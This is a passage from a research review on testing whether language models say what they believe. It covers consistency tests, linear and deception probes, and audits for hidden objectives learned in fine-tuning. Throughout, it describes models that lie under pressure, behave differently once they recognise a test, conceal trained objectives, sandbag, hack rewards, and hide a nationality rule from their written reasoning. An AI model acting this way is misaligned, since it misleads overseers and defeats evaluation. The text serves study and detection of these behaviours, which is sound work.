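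The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We can't simply say that the model did or didn't believe the claim, and the same may be true of many things models learn through fine-tuning.

The results for prompting show that a model can write code and make estimates that fit a claim it is only going along with, so passing a test of use doesn't prove that it believes the claim. Failing a test of challenge doesn't prove disbelief either, because many preference-trained models give up correct answers after a bare "Are you sure?" Combining the two kinds of test is more informative. If the model in the remedy test recommends herbal treatments to patients and defends them with reasons, but plans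 a hospital's budget as though they don't work, it is probably repeating what its graders would say. If it also plans the budget around them, the training has probably changed its belief.

### Consistency

Consistency tests go further than repeated sampling by rephrasing or translating the question and asking what follows from the answer. A style policy whose answer isn't based on a particular fact may answer these questions inconsistently.

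Agreement is informative only if it is unlikely to arise by chance. In MASK's yes/no check, a model that guessed at random would give five compatible answers one time in sixteen. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time would pass 59% of the time if "yes" were the compatible answer to all five questions, but less than 1% of the time if the two related questions required the opposite answer. Some questions should therefore be worded so that the compatible answer is the opposite of the others.

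Asking the same question in two languages can expose a human-predicting policy if speakers of those languages tend to believe different things. For example, many people in South Korea have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill. A human-predicting model might confirm this in Korean and deny it in English. The honest policy gives the same answer in both, unless the model has failed to connect what it learned in one language with what it learned in the other. So different answers are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove insincerity by themselves.

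A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Lin and colleagues found that paraphrasing the TruthfulQA questions barely changed the models' scores, so their false answers were stable too. The model trained on false baking advice would set the oven to 450 °F, budget for the extra wear and defend the temperature in a debate. This consistency is evidence that the model believes the claim, but whether the claim is true has to be checked against the world.

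Consistency does not rule out a human-predicting policy either. In ARC's vault example, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe however the question is phrased. It also answers no when asked whether the owner should call the police, because a person watching the video would conclude the same. Its answers are as consistent as that person's beliefs, so testing the consequences of its answers will expose it only where those beliefs conflict.

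### Finding out what a model knows by asking it

Most of these tests first have to establish what the model knows, and they usually do so by asking it, which is partly circular. A neutral prompt removes the pressure that the tester thought of, but a model that always predicts people's answers will still do so under a neutral prompt. MASK directly measures whether a model's answers to neutral prompts agree with its answers under pressure, so if such a model repeats the arthritis myth in both, MASK classifies it as honest but inaccurate, even if it has learned the correct fact.

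A tester can avoid this problem by supplying the fact. In 27% of the examples in MASK's private set, the system prompt tells the model the relevant facts and encourages it to give the user a false account, so the tester doesn't need to ask what it believes. The shop experiment used the same approach. It works well for testing whether a model passes on what it has been told, but less well for testing whether it truthfully reports facts it learned in pretraining.

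Another test is to give the model a task in which it succeeds only by acting on the truth. Suppose a model tells patients that a herbal remedy works. A tester could ask it to forecast the results of clinical trials of the remedy and reward it for accuracy. If it predicts that the remedy will fail, its answers to patients don't reflect everything it has learned. The tester has to be able to check the trial results, so this test can't be used for questions that nobody can answer.

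### When the model recognises a test

All of these tests also depend on a model behaving the same way when it is tested as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, during one experimental reinforcement learning run, the rate at which a model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Counts of how often a model says it is being tested may miss unstated recognition. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Measures of recognition can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong post about a later model, says that model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors did, while data from another auditing tool suggested the opposite.

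A model's measured lie rate can depend heavily on how often it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model lies in 40% of pressured situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, its measured lie rate is about 32%. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate is 2%, the same as for a model that never recognises tests and lies in 2% of pressured situations.

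A tester can check for this by presenting the same situation in several versions, some more obviously a test than others. If lies become more common as the versions become more realistic, the original score was too favourable. If the rate stays level, the tester still can't rule the problem out, because the model may have recognised even the most realistic version as a test.

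## Can a model's activations show whether it says what it believes?

Behavioural tests examine what a model writes, which may change when the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. Activations are relevant to Evans and colleagues' second condition for ascribing beliefs, which is that a belief should correspond in some natural way to the computations behind the model's behaviour.

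### How a linear probe works

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. A linear probe looks for one direction in that space along which true and false statements differ. Building one takes four steps:

1. Write statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru".
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activation vector h from one layer, for example at the last token.
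3. Fit a direction w. The simplest choice is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression instead adjusts w and an offset b until the formula below predicts the labels as well as possible.
4. Test the probe on a topic absent from its training data, such as the symbols of chemical elements.

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

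The test on a new topic is essential because a probe can fit its training statements by chance. If each vector has 4,000 numbers and there are only 1,000 training statements, some direction will almost always perfectly separate the statements labeled true from those labeled false, even if the labels are random. Negation can also cause errors. "Lyon is not in Peru" is true, but a probe that has only learned whether a city and a country belong together would give it a low score. Researchers therefore often include negated statements in the training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a probe that uses two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

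The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect one has 1, and one that gets everything backwards has 0.

### The search for truth without labels

People supply the labels for an ordinary truth probe, so the probe can learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. They wrote out each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word, and then fitted a probe p to minimise the average of

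$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the one that gave higher accuracy.

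Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model stayed at about 83%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss isn't specific to truth. Take any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. A probe that gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero. This proves only that such probes can exist, so the researchers also tested what CCS finds in practice:

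- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many CCS probes then detected the added word perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance.
- They added the opinion of a reviewer called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion and ignored the review.
- They showed the model examples in which Alice always gave wrong answers about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given.

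Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's stated opinion matched the one in the proposed answer. The results therefore don't prove that the model represented her beliefs. Whether the probe detected her beliefs or matching words, the result counts against CCS as a way of finding what the model knows. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments.

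*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by reducing the influence of prominent features unrelated to knowledge. Much of the later work returned to labelled examples and tried to choose ones that would make the probe generalise. Another line of work, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises, trains decoders to interpret activations.

### Models trained to be wrong about particular prompts

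Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to this question, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. If the prompt contained the name "Alice", the training label was correct. If it contained "Bob", the label followed a systematic error. For sums, for example, the "Bob" label was "true" only if the first digit of the given answer was one too high.

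Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that follows the truth and one that follows the answer the model will give produce the same results on Alice's prompts but different results on Bob's. Probes from the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those from later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. The researchers could choose a suitable layer using only Alice's prompts, by taking the earliest one whose probe worked nearly as well as the best layer's.

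In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. A probe that predicted the model's answers as Bob had an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, while a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. These figures are averages, and some results were much worse, such as 40% on a set of science questions. CCS recovered 54% in the hard test when it was trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions, although being able to use them all without labels was supposed to be its advantage.

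The models seem to have worked out the true answer even when Bob's answer didn't depend on it. In the addition task, Bob's answer was the true sum with one added to its first digit, so the models may have computed the sum only to produce his answer. But in another task, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted a second, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second contained a word such as "not" or "never". The best method still recovered 86% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition. The small models that Joshi and colleagues trained similarly computed both a true and a false answer.

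However, the set-up favours the probes, because fine-tuning also trained the model to give true answers whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, which would have maintained the computation that produces them. A model trained only to say what its graders accept might lose some of that computation, or never develop it for questions that no grader can answer.

### Facts that a model represents but doesn't state

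In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpressed knowledge in ordinary models rather than ones trained to give wrong answers. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They count a model as having hidden knowledge if scores from a probe give a larger share than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

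One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Across 8 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the model's output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in 3. Scores from asking the model whether each answer was true did so in 5, and the probe's scores did so in all 8.

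The probe measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based score, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling, the rough test of knowledge used earlier, would miss these facts.

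Some of the gap may exist because the researchers trained the probe on other questions of the same four kinds (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), while the output-based scores had no such training. The practical gain was also modest. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

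Hidden knowledge isn't evidence of dishonesty, because a model may fail to retrieve an answer it could recognise. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to concealment by training models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The best methods for revealing the secret supplied the beginning of an answer and let the model complete it, without using its activations.

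### Deception probes and false alarms

A deception probe is meant to detect the act of misleading someone, not whether a particular statement is true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which followed their approach, describes the training data as 306 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same true fact, but one begins with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be dishonest. The probe scores every token of a new answer, and the average is the answer's deception score.

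*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the original result with Llama 3.3 70B on role-play scenarios. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and detected 86.7% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones.

Most of the probe's alarms could still be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would detect about 87 of them and also flag 999 honest ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. This might be good enough for choosing which answers to investigate, but not for accusing a model of lying.

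A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using tools under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, higher than in the role-play test, but detected only 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The records came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The result shows that one model's activations can help identify another's deception, but not what Gemini believed.

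Larger models may be easier to probe. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported probe accuracy at chance level for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for reasoning models. But a probe is only as good as the examples researchers use to train and test it, and good examples are hard to get.

### When is an example of deception genuine?

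Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three ways in which an apparent example can mislead:

- **Reflex:** a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be similar.
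- **Role-play:** one MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a description of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
- **Changed beliefs:** when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually kept to this even after being told to stop role-playing. It may have come to believe the claim, in which case it wasn't lying.

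These problems affect the quirky models too, since Bob's errors could be automatic. This matters less for a truth probe, because the researchers know the right answer regardless of why the model gave a wrong one, but it leaves unclear what a deception probe has learned to detect.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to use only cases where a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, but these can't show whether a detector would catch a model that doesn't write its intention down. Another is to implant a false belief by fine-tuning, but someone still has to check that it worked. A third is to detect known falsehoods, which avoids having to prove intent but still requires deciding what the model believes and whether fiction counts. They claim only that nobody can yet properly test whether existing probes will fail on strategic deception.

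### Probes that follow obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, took the approach of detecting known falsehoods. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the character the model was playing. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer as 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested probes from earlier research on the answers.

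Each true answer originally followed the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character prompt. Two further tests checked what else the probes might follow:

- **Character's belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
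- **Obedience:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
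| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Repeating or contradicting supplied information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low scores for obedience mean that the earlier probes usually rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one. Models normally obey instructions and tell the truth, so examples of honest behaviour tend to show both obedience and truthfulness. The researchers trained their own probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, with labels based on the facts.

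Its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, since its training data was designed to remove those weaknesses. Its scores on the characters, which never fell below 0.90 on any of the three models, are better evidence because it had never trained on them. But other weaknesses probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the specialised tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

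### Truth, belief and what people would say

A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be following the truth, the model's belief, or what people would say is true. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so their results can't separate truth from belief. To do that, one needs claims about which the model is wrong. The table shows the score that each kind of probe should give:

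| Statement | Follows truth | Follows the model's belief | Follows what people would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | High | High | High |
| "Cakes bake at 450 °F", after training on articles that assume this | Low | High | High |
| "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", in a model that has learned otherwise but has graders who believe it | Low | Low | High |

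The false articles that Slocum and colleagues used would probably change both what the model believes about cakes and what it expects people to write about them. The cake claim therefore separates the truth from both the model's belief and what people would say, while the arthritis myth separates what people would say from both the truth and the model's belief. Before using the cake claim, a tester should run the earlier tests of whether the model uses the claim and keeps to it when challenged. If the model passes them but the probe gives the claim a low score, the correct temperature may remain in the activations without affecting what the model does.

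A tester can also supply the facts in the prompt, for example that a thief has replaced the diamond with a copy and the guard hasn't noticed. A probe that follows the model's belief should then give "The diamond is in the vault" a low score, while one that follows the guard's opinion should give it a high score. Four of the earlier probes scored at least 0.99 on the similar test of a character's belief, so probes don't always follow the opinion of whoever the prompt describes. This is weaker evidence that they don't follow the opinions of people in general, because the model may take those into account even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

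If researchers train a probe only on questions that people answer correctly, truth and human opinion fit the labels equally well, as the honest and human-predicting policies did. Whether the probe tracks truth or human opinion then depends on the layer, the fitting method and how the model represents each.

### Changing the direction and watching the answer

A probe may read information that the model never uses. To find out, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction while the model is working:

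$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here α sets the size and sign of the change. The change always alters the probe's own score, because it adds α‖w‖² to the probe's log-odds. The important test is whether it also alters the model's answers, and by more than a random change of the same size does.

Suppose a model tells patients that a herbal remedy works, and researchers push the activations for that claim towards "false". The effects should depend on what the direction represents:

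- If it represents the model's belief, the model should become more pessimistic when forecasting clinical trials of the remedy, and should plan a hospital's budget accordingly.
- If it represents what people would say, the model's predictions of opinion polls should change, and perhaps what it tells patients, but not its trial forecasts.
- If it only correlates with truth, none of these should change much.

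Some questions should be worded so that the answer "yes" fits the change, because the push might simply make the model write "no" more often.

Mallen and colleagues provide evidence that two probes can be about equally accurate even when the model relies much more on one probe's direction than on the other's. In their hard test, logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap and the simple difference between averages recovered 69%. But changing the directions found by taking the difference affected the models' answers far more.

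Researchers could also use the quirky models to test whether a direction represents truth or the answer the model is about to give. In the task about sentences that imply or contradict each other, Bob's answers depend only on words such as "not". Changing a truth direction should therefore alter the answers to Alice's prompts but not Bob's, while changing a direction for the upcoming answer should alter both.

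When removing a direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception. If the model can use any of these, removing one may do very little. *MechELK* (2026) includes a causal check in its search for hidden knowledge, and reports finding such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. We need to compare that figure with how often the method detects knowledge that the model lacks.

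### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which starts from causal effects instead of fitting a probe to labels. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the J-lens averages the effect of activations on later output over many contexts to find the concepts the model is ready to express. The Anthropic researchers compare these concepts to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for information available for report and deliberate reasoning.

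In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. Mallen and colleagues' probes also generalised best in middle layers, and Boxo and colleagues found that accuracy peaked there.

The J-lens doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false, so it avoids one source of human error. If the AI in ARC's vault reported that the diamond was safe while the lens showed "theft" and "camera", an investigator would have good reason to look further. But those concepts could be active because the AI represents a theft, has ruled one out, or is predicting what would worry the owner, and a list of concepts doesn't show which. The lens might also miss facts that the model represents but almost never writes, such as "Volvo Buses" in Gemma's case, because it looks for activations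 that affect the output.

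## Can an auditor find the objective that fine-tuning has taught?

A tester who checks a model for lies starts from a particular claim, such as that a herbal remedy works, but an auditor looking for a learned objective has no such starting point. The model might flatter everyone, favour one country in policy discussions, or invent sources only when the subject is AI safety, and an ordinary conversation gives little hint of which to test for. If an odd behaviour appears in one prompt in a thousand, an auditor who tries 500 random prompts has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once.

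Even when the auditor sees the behaviour, many objectives can fit it. A model that praises a weak business plan may have learned to agree with users, to write whatever its reward model scored highly, or to be cheerful about business. The auditor can tell these objectives apart by asking for harsh criticism of a plan, or for comments on a bad poem, but has to think of them first.

Most audits look for an objective in the weaker of the two senses described earlier, meaning a pattern that predicts what the model does. They don't establish whether anything inside the model represents that objective.

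### Four teams and a hidden objective

In a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the objective.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) describes how other researchers rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, and used DPO to discourage it from disclosing its objective. The replica has 52 behaviours, each exploiting a supposed bias of reward models. Its objective is close to that of the human-predicting policy, with a reward model in place of the human grader.

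A model with 52 unrelated habits and a model with one general objective would behave the same on every bias they had practised exploiting. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to test a bias that the model has read about but never practised exploiting. If the model exploits that bias too, a general objective explains its behaviour better than a list of habits does.

Later audits adopted two techniques from the study. In one, the auditor removes the chat formatting and has the model continue raw text. In the other, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Training against disclosure mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal more when it writes as someone else. Both techniques require control over the prompt format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. Access to the training data could help more directly, because an auditor could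 search it for documents describing the behaviour.

Three successes out of four show that such an audit can work, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Auditors did worse in another game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, which used models trained to sandbag, or hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including prompting, probes and further training, all failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

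### Automated auditors

A human team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the team with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate. The models cover 14 behaviours, several of which concern truthfulness. One model defers to users who are wrong, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

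The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour. They taught the behaviour with either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the model not to reveal the behaviour, either by having it imitate answers that didn't disclose it or by using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples.

The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The table gives the average success rate over 16 runs per model for the basic agent and for versions with an extra tool:

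| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. For example, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

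Some tools made the agent perform worse. When researchers steered a model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

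One tool worked well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that ordinary chat rarely exposed. The tool let the agent have the model write user messages. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different laboratories. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions trained by imitation not to confess.

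The scoring behind these success rates is lenient, because a list counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. If each successful list held only one correct guess, a 58% success rate would mean that only about 6% of all the guesses were right. The agent or a person would still have to test them, though Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it.

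The agent's success rate also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models taught with documents and then trained by imitation not to confess, but in only 22.2% on models taught with demonstrations and KTO. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion did best on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6% on the easier version. It may work there largely because it has the model produce more text like its training documents.

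### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Another approach is to compare a model before and after reward training and ask what reward would explain the change. This is inverse reinforcement learning. An auditor can rearrange the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

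The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it drops out when the auditor compares two answers. In the earlier arthritis example with β = 0.25, training raised the probability of the correct answer from 20% to about 93% and cut that of the myth from 80% to about 7%. The two log-ratios differ by 4, which fits the true reward gap of 1 with β = 0.25 and, equally well, a gap of 4 with β = 1.

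In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover a reward from samples alone. They train a network to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer from a set in which the baseline model wrote all the others, and they use the network's score as the reconstructed reward. In tests where they knew the original reward, the reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with it. New models trained on the reconstructed reward won about half of their comparisons with the original fine-tuned model, as they should if the two rewards teach much the same behaviour.

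They then split the reconstructed reward into readable features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. To find the features behind reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward), they looked for those that contributed unusually much on known examples of hacking. This identified hacked answers with over 90% precision. But the auditor needs those examples first, so the method is better at explaining a fault the auditor already suspects than at discovering others.

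In an earlier experiment, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models to avoid toxic language and recovered rewards from their outputs. The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the reward model used to train the language models.

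That last result is less encouraging for an audit than it looks. An auditor wants to recover the original reward, including its mistakes, and a reconstruction that agrees better with people's labels may have lost some of those mistakes. The researchers also contrasted non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so they had already built the relevant difference into the method's input.

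Both papers acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy. An auditor can distinguish a reward for true answers from a reward for answers that the grader believes only if the samples include questions that the grader gets wrong, as in the behavioural tests.

### Looking for the reward in activations and preferences

Reward training might also leave a readable trace of the feedback in the model's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict the feedback a text would have received, then compared the predictions with the true feedback.

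In their most detailed test, three small models learned to write positive film reviews. The reward added up sentiment scores from a published word list, so the researchers knew each word's true score. The probes usually got the sign right, for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative ones. But they ranked the words poorly, with a rank correlation with the true scores of between 0.02 and 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Even the highest correlation, the only statistically significant one, corresponds to putting about 55% of word pairs in the right order. For one model, the probe rated "precious" as mildly negative, although the list scored it 2.7 out of a possible 4.

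The models may never have learned such fine distinctions, or the probes may have failed to read them. Marks and colleagues found larger errors for words the models seldom wrote, which somewhat supports the first explanation.

When the probes only had to distinguish positive from negative feedback, on models trained to be helpful or to be toxic, they were at least 99.8% accurate. This is weak evidence that they detected something the models learned from reward training, because any language model probably represents the difference between polite and toxic text. The probes should also be fitted to the same models before fine-tuning. If they are equally accurate there, they are detecting something learned in pretraining.

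An auditor who has the reward model or the preference data can look for faults there first. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets and reports that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the preference signal. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that 5 to 10 concepts, such as the use of several paragraphs under headings, accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

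Researchers have also split the activations of a 7-billion-parameter reward model into features and removed them one at a time to see how its scores changed. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Telling the user "you're right, I'm wrong" raised scores considerably. These results suggest that the reward model penalizes admitting ignorance and rewards sycophancy, which could make a language model trained with it less truthful.

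The removed features never explained the whole difference in score, however, and the researchers looked mainly at the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest gaps. Some of the penalty for "I don't know" may also be deserved, since one test question was about the capital of France, which any useful assistant should know. Even a full account of the reward model would describe only what training rewarded, which needn't be what the language model learned.

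### Do models say what reward training taught them?

Asking the model what it has learned would be much easier. *Do models say what they learn*, a self-described preliminary write-up, tests whether a learned rule appears in a model's written reasoning. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO to judge loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision.

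After training, the model followed the nationality rule about 99.5% of the time on new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its answers, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model called this deficit minor for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

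The reasoning still influenced the decisions. In cases where it didn't mention nationality, the experimenters swapped the nationality in the prompt but kept the original reasoning, and about 85% of the decisions stayed the same. Nationality seems to have biased the reasoning, which then led to the decision. Someone who read a single application would see a plausible case for the outcome. The bias becomes obvious only when an auditor who already suspects nationality compares many applications.

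A simple explanation in the write-up is that reward training can't reinforce an admission the model never makes. The same problem arose with "I don't know". More complicated strategies may be harder to leave unstated, because the model needs the written steps to carry them out. The write-up cites work by Baker and colleagues in which advanced reasoning models usually described the exploits they had learned in programming tasks.

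*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* tests whether models that have learned a game can answer direct questions about it, such as "Explain the rules of the game". Models that had learned to play without written reasoning made up explanations. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first learned an unfamiliar grid game, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and they still couldn't explain the rules. Some models could state the rule for sorting a list in increasing order, though perhaps only because it is the obvious guess.

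A model can therefore give a wrong explanation without lying, because it may have learned a rule without learning to describe it, much as a native speaker can use a tense correctly without being able to explain it. For the same reason, a model's sincere report that it has no hidden objective is poor evidence that it has none.

### Training a model to report on itself

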